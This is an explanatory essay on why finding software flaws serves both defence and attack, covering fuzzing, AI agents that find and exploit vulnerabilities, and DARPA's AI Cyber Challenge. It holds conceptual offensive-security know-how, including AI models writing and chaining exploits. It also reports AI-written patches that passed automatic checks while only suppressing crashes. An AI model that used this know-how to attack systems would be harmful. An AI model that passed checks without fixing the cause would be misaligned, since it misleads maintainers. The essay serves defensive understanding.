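# Finding Software Vulnerabilities: Why the Same Knowledge Serves Defence and Attack

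## Software vulnerabilities and how they are found

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's data or taking over the machine. Software makers look for flaws to repair them, while thieves and spies want to use them. Anyone who finds a flaw in order to repair it also learns much of what an attacker needs to know. This overlap causes most disputes over who should be told about a flaw and who may use powerful tools to look for one.

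### A flaw in a small image reader

Take an invented program that shows pictures. Each picture file begins with a number, the length of the picture data, and then come the data themselves. The programmer wrote this:

```c
stated = read_number(file);         /* the length the file declares    */
pixels = load_rest(file, &actual);  /* the bytes that follow, counted  */
for (i = 0; i < stated; i++)
    draw(pixels[i]);
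```

The second line sets aside just enough memory for the bytes that arrive. The loop then draws as many bytes as the file declares, which need not be the same number. In every picture that an ordinary drawing program saves, the two numbers agree, so the mistake can sit there for years without anyone noticing. But a file that declares 60,000 bytes and carries ten sends the loop far past the end of the picture. At first the program simply draws whatever happens to lie next in memory. If it runs on into memory that it has no right to read, the operating system stops it, and the image reader crashes. One line, placed before the loop, repairs it:

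```c
if (stated > actual) return BAD_FILE;
```

A *bug* is any mistake in a program, so this mistake is a bug no matter who uses the program. It becomes a *vulnerability* when an outsider can choose the file. A bug can become a vulnerability long after the code was written. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a mistake in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Some definitions are broader. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, also counts bad settings, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems in its guide *Vulnerability*.

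The file that declares 60,000 bytes and carries ten is a *proof of concept*. It shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, and it does no harm beyond closing a window. Many security researchers, however, use the term for code that carries out an attack. An *exploit* is a working means of gaining access, data or control. Suppose a website uses the image reader to shrink the pictures that visitors upload, and sends each small picture back. The stray bytes now return to the visitor as coloured dots, and some of them may be pieces of another visitor's password. *Weaponization* is the work of getting from the crash to a method that reliably yields something worth having, and its difficulty varies widely. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The *patch* is the line added to fix the flaw, once the maker has shipped it in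 a new version.

Mistakes of this sort are common enough to have their own entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses, MITRE's *CWE-125*, which calls them out-of-bounds reads. Its sample code includes a program that copies as many bytes as an incoming message claims to contain, and its real cases include Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed memory that could contain private encryption keys. Real image readers have these mistakes too. In February 2026, a notice on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) described an out-of-bounds read in libpng, a standard library for PNG pictures. The flaw had been in the affected function since its first version. The pictures that trigger it are valid under the PNG standard, so a check for false lengths, like the one above, would not have caught it.

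### Ways of searching

The most direct method is to read the code. A reviewer finds the places where outside data enter and follows each value through the program, checking what happens if the value is absurd. For four lines of code, this takes a minute. It can be just as easy in important software if someone looks at the right lines. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, found a flaw in the core of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment in the code, the program should reuse a block of memory if it is large enough, but the comparison below the comment is the wrong way round. Apple shipped that code on 26 September 2023 and fixed it on 24 March 2026. But the Linux kernel, the core of another operating system, has more than 30 million lines, and few people are qualified to review the parts where several things happen at once.

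A static analysis tool examines a program without running it. The tool builds a model of how data move through the program and searches the model for dangerous patterns. One common form, taint analysis, marks every value that an outsider can choose and tracks where it goes. In the image reader, it would find that `stated` comes from the file and sets the limit of the loop with no check in between. The model allows behaviour that the real program cannot show, which leads to false alarms. If another part of the program had already rejected files with false lengths, a tool that failed to connect that check to the loop would still report the loop. Static analysis also needs a rule that describes what to search for. Out-of-bounds reads follow a pattern, and MITRE rates static analysis highly effective against them. A missing permission check is harder to find, as Bajaj and colleagues point out,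 because the flaw is an absence of code, and recognising it requires knowing what the application is for.

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer might start from one valid image file and change bytes at random, eventually changing the length recorded in the file. The program may then read a few bytes too far. This often causes no crash, so testers build the program with a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which reports the first access outside the memory the program should be using. The result is a file that triggers the fault every time, called a proof of concept, but the programmer still has to work out which mistake caused the fault.

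Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further. This makes them efficient but also causes them to miss some flaws. Bajaj and colleagues found a Linux flaw that appears only when two tasks running at the same time cross within a very short interval. Until that happens, no new code runs, so the fuzzer has nothing to guide it towards the flaw. The flaw lasted from January 2022 until a one-line repair in March 2026, although Google's fuzzer had been testing the kernel continuously since 2016. Fuzzing missed the FFmpeg flaw for a similar reason, since triggering it requires a single video frame cut into tens of thousands of pieces, and real video uses a handful.

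The newest method uses agents, which are language models with tools for opening files, running commands and reading the results. Carlini and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, put the program and its source code on an isolated machine and give the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis, runs the program to test it, and repeats this until it reports either a flaw with a proof of concept or no flaw. To spread the search, they first have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw, then run a separate agent on each file, starting with the highest-rated. A final agent reads the reports and discards the trivial ones. An agent testing the image reader would suspect the loop, write the file with the false length, run the program on it under AddressSanitizer and see the fault. If the program rejected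 the file, the agent would drop the idea or change it.

Older methods such as fuzzing remain in use. In the Linux case, an agent picked out the related functions and directed the fuzzer at them, and the fuzzer produced the crash. The agent then took several hours and many failed attempts to work out the cause and write a proof of concept.

How much to trust an agent's report depends mostly on how it can be checked. Memory errors can be checked automatically. Carlini and colleagues say that Firefox's developers received 112 reports from an earlier Anthropic model and that every one proved real. Web applications have no equivalent automatic check. Bajaj and colleagues used agents to test about 25 of them, and the agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept that they had run. A second round of agents eliminated half of the reports, but the researchers still found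 many false alarms when they reviewed the rest by hand. One reported vulnerability exposed passwords only to a developer who already had the organisation's credentials.

Progress has still been quick. In November 2024, the security writer Schneier (2024) judged in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* that AI was not yet very good at this. By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had reported thousands of serious flaws, most of them not yet fixed. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that the coding tool Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3, succeeds on 84.5% of tasks in CyberGym, a test in which agents must reproduce known flaws in real software. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because a model may remember known flaws from its training data, which is why Carlini and colleagues turned to undiscovered ones.

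### Numbers and scores

Once a flaw is public, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2025-14847. Attackers can use a flaw before it has a number. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that partner organisations around the world assign the numbers and publish one record per flaw, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. Bajaj and colleagues put the total for 2025 at 48,244. The database used in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) held 418,263 records on 3 November 2026.

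Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-25646* (2026) gives the libpng flaw a 7.0, which counts as "High". The base score, which is the one most people quote, describes only the flaw itself. According to *An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025), other parts of the system adjust for whether exploits exist, whether there is a fix, and how much the software matters to a particular organisation. A flaw scored 8 in a program that nobody can reach from outside may therefore be less urgent than a flaw scored 6 that criminals are using today.

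### The life of a flaw

The table follows the image reader's flaw from beginning to end, with invented dates, next to a similar real flaw in MongoDB, a widely used database program. That flaw, CVE-2025-14847, nicknamed MongoBleed, also came from handling lengths wrongly. A server that received a message with mismatched lengths could send back leftover contents of its memory before the sender had logged in.

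| Stage | Image reader (invented) | MongoDB |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 4 March 2019 | 2017 |
| Found | 11 May 2026 | 12 December 2025 |
| Reported to the maker | 13 May 2026 | No separate step; the maker's own engineers found it |
| Patched | 30 June 2026 | Fix developed and tested 12–14 December; CVE record public 19 December |
| Patch installed | From 30 June 2026; on some machines never | MongoDB's own cloud service by 18 December; other users' servers later, some never |

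The image reader's flaw is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability with no fix available, from 4 March 2019 until 30 June 2026. Nobody knows about it for the first seven years, and the maker spends the last seven weeks working on a fix. Finders often set a deadline for this work. If someone else had found the flaw in 2023 and kept quiet, they could have attacked every copy of the program. In a 2012 study cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Bilge and Dumitraş identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days.

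Sources define "zero-day" differently, which matters when comparing their counts. Anthropic uses the term for flaws previously unknown to the software's developers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) counts an exploited flaw as a zero-day if the first recorded exploitation was on or before the day its CVE record appeared, and as an "n-day" if it was later.

The *patch gap* is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given machine. MongoDB (2025) reports that it had patched its whole cloud service a day before it published the CVE record, so its cloud customers had almost no gap. People who ran their own servers had to install the fix themselves. MongoDB announced the flaw on its community forum on 23 December. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that exploit code was public on 25 December and that attempts to use it followed within days. On 29 December the US cybersecurity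 agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack, according to the US national vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2025-14847*). InfoQ's *MongoBleed Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Read Data from MongoDB's Heap Memory* (2026) cited an estimate of roughly 87,000 potentially exposed servers and noted that some versions too old for support would never get the fix.

Few flaws are documented this completely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to reconstruct the dates for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98% of them but a patch for only 15.7%, and the public data never showed when the maker first heard of the problem. Even the "exploited" dates mostly record the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack. Any statistic about how fast attackers or defenders move therefore depends on incomplete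 and often imprecise dates.

### What "dual-use" means here

Something is dual-use when it serves both protection and harm. In this field, it is often a single sentence describing a flaw. From "The image reader relies on the length written in the file", a maintainer can learn which check to add and an attacker can learn which number to falsify. The skill of finding and describing such flaws is also dual-use. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made their model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them, and that they had not trained it specifically for either.

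Once a maintainer knows about a vulnerability, they still have to write a fix, test it and get it onto other people's machines. An attacker with the same knowledge still has to build an exploit and find an unpatched copy of the program that they can reach.

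## Why searching to repair and searching to attack are the same work

The case for treating the two searches as one job rests on three premises:

1. To repair a flaw that nobody yet knows about, someone has to locate it and see what triggers it.
2. An attacker who wants to use such a flaw has to do the same.
3. Nothing in those steps depends on what the searcher intends.

If all three premises hold, the search yields knowledge that can be used for repair or attack. In December 2025, OpenAI made the softer claim that defensive and offensive work "often" rely on the same knowledge and techniques. That claim is easier to support because each premise has exceptions.

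### Four shared steps

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the image reader searches it for flaws, and so does a thief who wants passwords from websites that use the program to shrink visitors' pictures.

They begin by choosing a target. The engineer's employer has mostly settled that already, while the thief could pick any program that many websites run. In this program, both go to the code that reads files from outsiders, since an outsider can reach a mistake there. Next they form the hypothesis that the loop relies on the length written in the file. To test it, they trigger the fault by making a file with a false length and running the program on it. Finally they explain the cause. Many different mistakes could produce the same crash, so they trace it back to the missing comparison between the two lengths. Both now have the same file and could write the same one-sentence description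 of the flaw.

Some research on human searchers is consistent with this argument. Votipka and colleagues studied testers, who examine software before its release, and hackers, who examine it afterwards, and derived one common process of discovery from both groups. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* builds on this study and adds an explicit step for selecting the software. The study supports the third premise only in part, because its two groups differ in when they examine a program, which is little evidence about people who mean harm.

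AI agents offer a clearer test, because their instructions are on record. An attacker could have given a model the same instructions that Carlini and colleagues gave theirs. Their short instruction stated no purpose. For the operating system FreeBSD, they added that they wanted exploits, so that they could report the most serious flaws first.

For any particular flaw, the steps from hypothesis to explanation are the same whether the searcher wants to repair it or attack it. Intent affects where people search and when they stop. A thief can stop after finding one useful flaw, and will skip a program whose users have nothing worth stealing.

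### Repairs without proof, attacks without a search

The first premise is too strong. An engineer who suspects a flaw in the loop can add the missing check without making the bad file. The check takes one line and does no harm if the suspicion was wrong. Kernel developers routinely work this way. According to the Linux kernel documentation, almost any bug in the kernel might be exploitable, and often nobody can tell at the time of the fix. The team that assigns CVE numbers to kernel flaws therefore errs on the side of assigning one.

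The fuzzer that found a Linux flaw from November 2024 labelled it an out-of-bounds read, because its checker reports only the first bad access. Carlini and colleagues explain that the same mistake also let an attacker change bits of memory, which is more dangerous. Their model later used it to build an exploit. Repairing the flaw did not require anyone to notice this. Some defences go further and remove whole kinds of flaw without anyone searching for individual ones.

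An engineer who skips the trigger, however, cannot be sure that the repair works, so a careful defender returns to the shared steps after writing the patch. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that repairs reported flaws and tests each patch by trying to trigger the flaw again. Some of the inputs it produced worked on both the old version and the version with the maintainers' official fix. Such an input shows that the official fix is incomplete. It also gives anyone else a proof of concept for software that its users believe they have already fixed, so the researchers withhold these inputs until the project ships a better patch.

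The second premise applies only to attackers who want an undiscovered flaw. Many others can study a published patch, or trick an employee into giving up a password, which requires no software flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that zero-days are scarce in incident records because attackers use cheaper methods when those work, so the scarcity does not show that zero-days are of little use.

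These attackers never search for flaws themselves. But if someone else has gone through the four steps and published the result, they can start from that explanation, even if they were unable or unwilling to do the work. The defender's knowledge may therefore help a lazy or unskilled attacker more than a skilled one who would have found the flaw anyway.

### Where the paths part

Once they understand the cause, the engineer still has to write, test and distribute a patch, and the thief still has to build an exploit and find a website running the old version. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) expresses doubt about AI for defence because patching a vulnerability often takes broader testing and understanding than finding one. Large organisations also test updates before installing them, because a bad update can break the systems they depend on.

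*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models handle security requests, uses a real flaw in the programming language PHP to show how the stages differ. Analysing the flaw means explaining that poor error handling can make PHP write outside its memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory checker. An exploit gives the attacker control of a command line on someone else's server.

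The amount of work between the last two stages varies from flaw to flaw. Saebo and colleagues score each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how little work remains before it does real damage. A proof of concept that scores 1 only shows that an outsider can reach the flaw, while one that scores 4 already does what the attacker wants, or would after a trivial substitution. The image reader's bad file could score 1 or 4, depending on whether it merely crashes the program on a home computer or makes a website leak a password.

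Experts often disagree about how risky a proof of concept is. When three security researchers scored the proofs of concept in *CyberDualEval*, any two of them gave the same score only 52.5% of the time. In 82.4% of comparisons, both scores fell on the same side of the study's line between safe and risky. In the rest, one score counted as safe and the other as risky. Experts applying a rule that permits proofs of concept and forbids exploits would disagree in a similar way.

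Still, repairing flaws and exploiting them call for partly different abilities, as Anthropic's models show. In early 2026 the company described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that, in several hundred attempts, it turned the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice. When they repeated the experiment with Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. By June, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic was reporting exploits for newly disclosed flaws in hours instead of weeks. So a system can have the shared skills and lack the attacker's, but in this case the gap lasted only about a month, until the next model.

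Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because other protections in the kernel prevented it. Such a finding is useless to an attacker, at least for now, but a kernel developer can still use it to write a patch.

Defenders also write exploits on purpose. In the FreeBSD search, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that looked unexploitable from the code, because a standard protection normally stops that kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues learned that the protection did not cover that piece of code only when they had a working exploit. Without the exploit, they might have ranked the flaw far too low. A maintainer with hundreds of reports and time for ten has good reason to want exploits, so having one is weak evidence of bad intent.

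*Demystifying the Mythos* argues that the bottleneck is moving from mechanical search to judging which flaws are exploitable, deciding which to fix first, and producing repairs that maintainers can accept. If so, the shared steps are becoming a smaller part of the total work for both sides. The knowledge those steps produce is as dual-use as before, but more now depends on which side completes the later steps faster.

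### What differs between the two searchers

Saebo and colleagues repeat the usual view that a defender must find and fix every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. This is right for the image reader, but it needs two qualifications.

On a well-protected system, an attacker often needs more than one flaw, because a single kernel flaw frequently allows just one forbidden action, such as reading memory or writing to it. Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen cases in which their model combined two, three or four Linux flaws into one exploit. A defender can break such an exploit by repairing any one of its flaws. Attackers leave most flaws alone, and *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) puts the share ever exploited below 6%. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which flaws those will be, so defenders repair many that no attacker would have used.

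Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the searcher means to repair it or exploit it, but the attacker can gain much more from it. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites Eric Rescorla, who asked a 2004 workshop on the economics of security whether finding security holes is a good idea at all. If a program has a thousand flaws, repairing one leaves 999, and the program is about as unsafe as before. An attacker who finds one of the thousand has a way in. How far this worry applies depends on how many flaws real programs contain and how often two searchers find the same one.

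Defenders also have an advantage, because they have the source code, the documentation and colleagues who remember why the code was written as it was. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, since attackers can download the same code, and it is shrinking for commercial software too. In April 2026, Schneier expected that AI would soon find flaws in shipped products without their source code. The day his essay appeared on his blog, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview was already doing this. The model reconstructed plausible source code from the finished program, searched it for flaws, and checked the possible flaws against the original program. They had found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way.

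The defender's other major advantage is the right to change the program. The maker of the image reader can remove the flaw from every future copy, while a thief can use it only in copies that still have it.

These differences mostly leave the search itself unchanged. Source code and documentation make the shared steps easier without altering them. The right to change the program matters only after the search. Defenders search longer because they want to find every flaw, but each flaw takes the same work to find. The exception is that defenders can repair a suspected flaw without first proving it. An engineer who does this by adding a check has never made the bad file and may not know that the loop could leak passwords. That engineer has done less of the attacker's work than a colleague who proves every flaw before fixing it, though an attentive reader can still learn from the patch where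 to look.

### The lock controversy of 1851

People argued about this long before there was software. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Réaumur, writing about locks for the Académie des Sciences, asked whether explaining how to open them would teach thieves. He answered that thieves already knew more about it than he did. He also made essentially the same point as the first premise, that one should learn to open locked doors in order to learn to secure them.

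Hobbs and Dodd quote Réaumur with approval in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). A. C. Hobbs was an American lock expert who came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 and announced that he could pick the best English locks. On 22 July, before eleven witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on a vault door in Westminster in 25 minutes, without doing any damage. He then took up a challenge from Bramah, another famous lock firm, which for years had displayed a padlock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it after 51 hours of work over sixteen days, and the arbitrators awarded him the money.

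Bramah protested that nobody had watched the lockpicker work and that he had screwed an apparatus to the wood around the lock, which someone would have noticed on an iron door. The Exhibition's jury also doubted that a lock was insecure just because someone had picked it under conditions a burglar could hardly ever obtain. A software maker can raise a similar objection to a proof of concept that works only on a test machine. In response, the treatise quotes Chubb's own description of professional burglars, who watched a bank for as long as necessary, bribed its servants and had its keys copied.

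Its main argument, though, is that silence about lock-picking keeps only honest people ignorant. Hobbs and Dodd write that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and knew about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. Publicity also leads to better locks. Years earlier, someone had advertised a service opening Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and within days or weeks one of Bramah's employees devised a countermeasure. After 1851 Chubb brought out three improved locks.

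One reason for caution about this case is that Hobbs was promoting a competing American lock, so he gained from showing that the English ones were weak. Another is that the claim that thieves already knew the method is an assertion, which *Fraser's Magazine* disputed in 1852. It wrote that very few people had known how to pick these locks, although an encyclopaedia had explained the method nearly twenty years before, and that Hobbs had now taught it to every lock-picker in England who had "the requisite tools and fingers". The improved locks were also little help to people who had the old ones on their doors.

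The treatise favours telling the public that a lock is weak, and usually how, but it does not publish everything. It says that a skilled thief with occasional access to the open lock might be able to make a false key for a new lock by E. B. Denison, but it leaves out the method as "not advisable to publish".

People have long made this argument. The computer scientist Matt Blaze reprinted the passage about rogues in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* after locksmiths objected to his paper on master keys.

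### Knowledge, tools and access

The remark about tools and fingers in *Fraser's Magazine* illustrates the difference between knowing how to do something and being able to do it, which the word "dual-use" tends to hide. A burglar who knew how to pick a lock still needed the instruments, practice, and enough undisturbed time at the door.

In the image reader example, the knowledge is the sentence about the missing check, and the tools are the fuzzer or AI agent that helped find it. The thief and the engineer can both use these, because attackers and defenders differ mostly in their access. The thief needs a website that runs an unpatched copy and accepts pictures from strangers, while the engineer needs permission to change the program and a way to get the new version onto other people's machines.

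The distinction matters to anyone who wants to control misuse. A company can decide who uses its tool, and an operator can take a vulnerable machine off the network, but nobody can take back a published description of a flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes intertwined debates over disclosing flaws, releasing tools and teaching people to use them. It also shows how a rule aimed at one of these activities can restrict another. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their control list, and a 2021 EU regulation also covers it. Critics object that these controls on tools also hinder researchers who want to share knowledge of a flaw with a colleague abroad or report one to a foreign company for a reward.

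AI makes knowledge, skill and access harder to keep apart. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way into a program, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit. In Hobbs's day, the manual skill to pick a lock took years to develop. Mythos Preview supplied both the knowledge and the skill, so an attacker would have needed only access.

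### Hard cases

People can discover a vulnerability without searching for one. For example, a download may break off halfway and leave a damaged image file that crashes the image reader. A user who doesn't know what the crash means may then post the file to a public forum to ask what is wrong with it. The file is a proof of concept, and maintainers can use it to find the missing check, as can anyone else who recognises what it is. The conclusion of this section's opening argument therefore holds even without a search, because a file or sentence that reveals a flaw is useful to both sides however it came about.

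A vague report is harder to classify. "The image reader mishandles lengths" may be true, but it gives neither the engineer nor the thief a file or a line number. After Hobbs opened the padlock, Bramah's firm knew that its lock had a weakness and roughly how he had worked, yet it wrote to a newspaper: "we cannot open it ourselves, with the knowledge Mr. Hobbs has given us". Someone who gets such a report has to repeat most of the shared steps, but knows that there is something to find. Google's Big Sleep agent did this in 2025, when it used traces of a planned attack to find a flaw in the database program SQLite. Vagueness slows both sides, but it does less harm to a side that already has the details, such as an attacker who knows the flaw or a maker who has received the full report in private.

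The argument is weakest for software that nobody can update, because it assumes that a defender who understands a flaw can then patch it. Schneier points to internet-connected devices and old industrial systems, many of which have no security team and some of which cannot be patched at all. Knowing about a flaw in such a system is useful mainly to attackers. Owners can still disconnect the device, replace it, or filter out suspicious input before it reaches the device, and they need to know about the flaw to see why they should. But each owner has to act separately, whereas one exploit may work against every unit sold.

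Cryptocurrencies are in between. Their software can change, but *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosures in Cryptocurrencies* explains that a decentralised system by design gives no single party the authority to push out a fix. Somebody has to persuade many independent operators to install it, and a convincing explanation of the danger may tell a thief what to look for. A thief who works out the flaw before they install the fix can profit from it quickly and anonymously.

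## AI systems built to find and fix flaws

Language models raise many false alarms, so the main AI systems for finding flaws generally require an input that triggers a suspected flaw before treating it as real. Much of the work of a system meant for defence is therefore producing such inputs, called proofs of concept.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Teams had to build a "cyber reasoning system", which finds and repairs flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), such systems wrote exploits against one another as well as patches. The new contest removed the attacks and switched to real open-source software, as Zhang, Park and colleagues explain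 in *SoK* (2026), a study based on the finalists' code and the contest's records. Taesoo Kim, who co-wrote the study, belongs to the winning team.

The organisers took copies of well-known software, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in them. They made most of the flaws by hand, imitating old ones, so that a model could not rely on a memorised answer. In a "full scan", a system had twelve hours to search a whole program. In a "delta scan", it had six hours to examine one recent change, as a maintainer might check each new contribution. The software came with harnesses, which are small programs that feed test data to one part of a larger program, and a system had to trigger the flaw through a harness.

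| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of concept (the organisers said "proof of vulnerability") | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the submissions that concern one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three earned fewer points the later they were submitted. A submission's full points were multiplied by 0.5 + (time left) / (2 × time allowed), so one made at the last moment earned half. The organisers then multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. A patch earned three times as many points as a proof of concept submitted at the same time.

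The organisers tested each patch by running the repaired program on every proof of concept that any team had submitted for that flaw, plus their own. The best test of a repair was therefore a collection of working proofs of concept, which an attacker would also want to start from. Those for the planted flaws were useless elsewhere, because the flaws existed only in the contest's copies of the software. But the systems also found real flaws, and the proofs of concept for those worked on real software.

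### Inside the finalists' systems

The teams produced proofs of concept in two main ways. One was to improve fuzzing. Random changes to a PDF or a spreadsheet mostly produce files that the program rejects at once, so the fuzzer rarely reaches the code beyond the initial checks. A model can read the code, work out what a valid file looks like, and write a short Python program that generates suitable files. For the image reader, it might write a script that produces valid image files with unusual lengths for the fuzzer to start from.

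The other method was to have a model pick out suspicious places in the code and then try to write an input that triggered a fault at each one. Some teams used one agent to get the program to run the suspicious code and another to trigger the fault. Zhang and colleagues call the second an "exploit" agent, although it only had to cause a crash. Most teams connected the two methods by passing inputs that nearly worked to the fuzzers for further changes.

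The three leading systems differed mainly in how much they left to the language models. Team Atlanta's Atlantis combined as many independent methods as the team could usefully add, including eight patching agents, and stopped when any of the eight produced a valid patch. Trail of Bits, a security company, built Buttercup out of fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. It avoided the most expensive models, reasoning that a cheaper one is enough if the engineers have broken the problem down well. Theori, another company, gave the agents in its system, RoboDuck, the most freedom. RoboDuck kept a list of suspected flaws and organised everything else around it.

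Lower in the table, Fuzzing Brain ran 23 strategies, each in its own script, and had AI write over 90% of its code. Shellphish's system coordinated 53 components but missed some flaws that simpler tools could handle.

All seven systems used a similar loop for patching. An agent wrote a repair, rebuilt the program and reran the proof of concept. Most systems also ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the agent got the result and tried again. Four systems had a separate stage for working out the cause before writing a repair. The proof of concept helped with this diagnosis as well as the check, since the crash report shows where the program went wrong. Three teams also tried to patch flaws they had not managed to trigger, but they held those patches back for a while because they would lose points for a wrong one.

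### What they found

The final lasted about 143 hours. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

In the final, the systems found 86% of the 63 planted flaws and patched 68%. Carney, the contest's manager, gave lower figures of 77% and 61% in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, based on a total of 70 planted flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, and Zhang and colleagues also list 63. DARPA's article still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but it is a share of all the planted flaws. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of 59 flaws and patched 25%.

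The 86% needs context, because many of the flaws were not hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary set of fuzzers on the same software, using the right harnesses, and found 34 of the 63. The organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find so that they could test patching. The 22 flaws that the finalists found and the fuzzers missed are a better measure of what AI added. Many of these could be triggered only by an input in a complicated format, or by one that would still be dangerous after the program had decoded or decompressed it.

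Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori, mostly because its system kept working after the other two had stopped partway through. Theori would have come second if it had not lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions.

DARPA also gives a cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof of concept, a patch, a verdict or a bundle. One flaw could therefore account for several successes, and for more if several teams found it. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found. That figure is too high as an estimate for a single system, because the seven systems did much of the same work in parallel.

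The patches were less trustworthy than the proofs of concept. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code a working trigger for each flaw and asked it for a repair. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but two reviewers read them and found 20 wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by setting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Most of the contest's finalists had a higher share of accurate patches, but Theori and Fuzzing Brain had a lower one. Under the contest's rules, which also penalised surplus patches, 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches were accurate, compared with 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's.

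Anyone can run a proof of concept and see at once whether it works, but a maintainer who receives an automatically generated patch still has to read and understand it. The part of the output that an attacker could use therefore needs the least human checking.

### Real flaws and real repairs

DARPA counted 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs, and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws in ten projects, of which the systems patched 12, and do not explain the difference. Most of the 25 look fairly mild. In 14 cases, a Java program ran out of memory or of space for nested calls, which would normally let an attacker crash a service but not take it over. Only two are listed as buffer overflows, in which a program uses memory beyond the end of the space set aside for some data.

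Carney also concluded from the final that the process of finding a flaw "may empower patch development" where other ways of generating code struggle. Some evidence supports this. The finalists patched 16 planted flaws that Claude Code and a simpler patching agent could not, even though both started with a working trigger. Four flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, went unpatched because no system ever triggered them. But the finalists had newer models and more elaborate patching tools, which could explain the 16 extra patches just as well.

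Other results show that triggering a flaw is neither necessary nor enough to patch it. Three of the 11 patches for real flaws came without a proof of concept. In the network program shadowsocks, the organisers had planted the same mistake at five places in one long function, and some systems that had triggered it at one place repaired the others too. In the Java library POI, several teams together triggered seven flaws, but no team successfully patched any of them. The evidence suggests that triggering a flaw usually makes it easier to patch, as most of the teams assumed when they designed their systems.

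### The public release and the 2026 follow-up

DARPA required the teams to release their systems as open-source software so that they would reach defenders quickly. Four were available on the day of the announcement, and the other three followed. Attackers can also download the systems and use only the part that finds flaws. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but answer that the systems also repair flaws. They compare the systems to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, which is based on the idea that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers use them.

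That answer depends on defenders running the tools, which was hard at first because the finalists had designed their systems for large cloud clusters, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Zhang and colleagues see this as a barrier for small teams of developers, who need something that runs cheaply on one machine. It is probably a greater barrier for a volunteer maintainer than for a well-funded criminal group.

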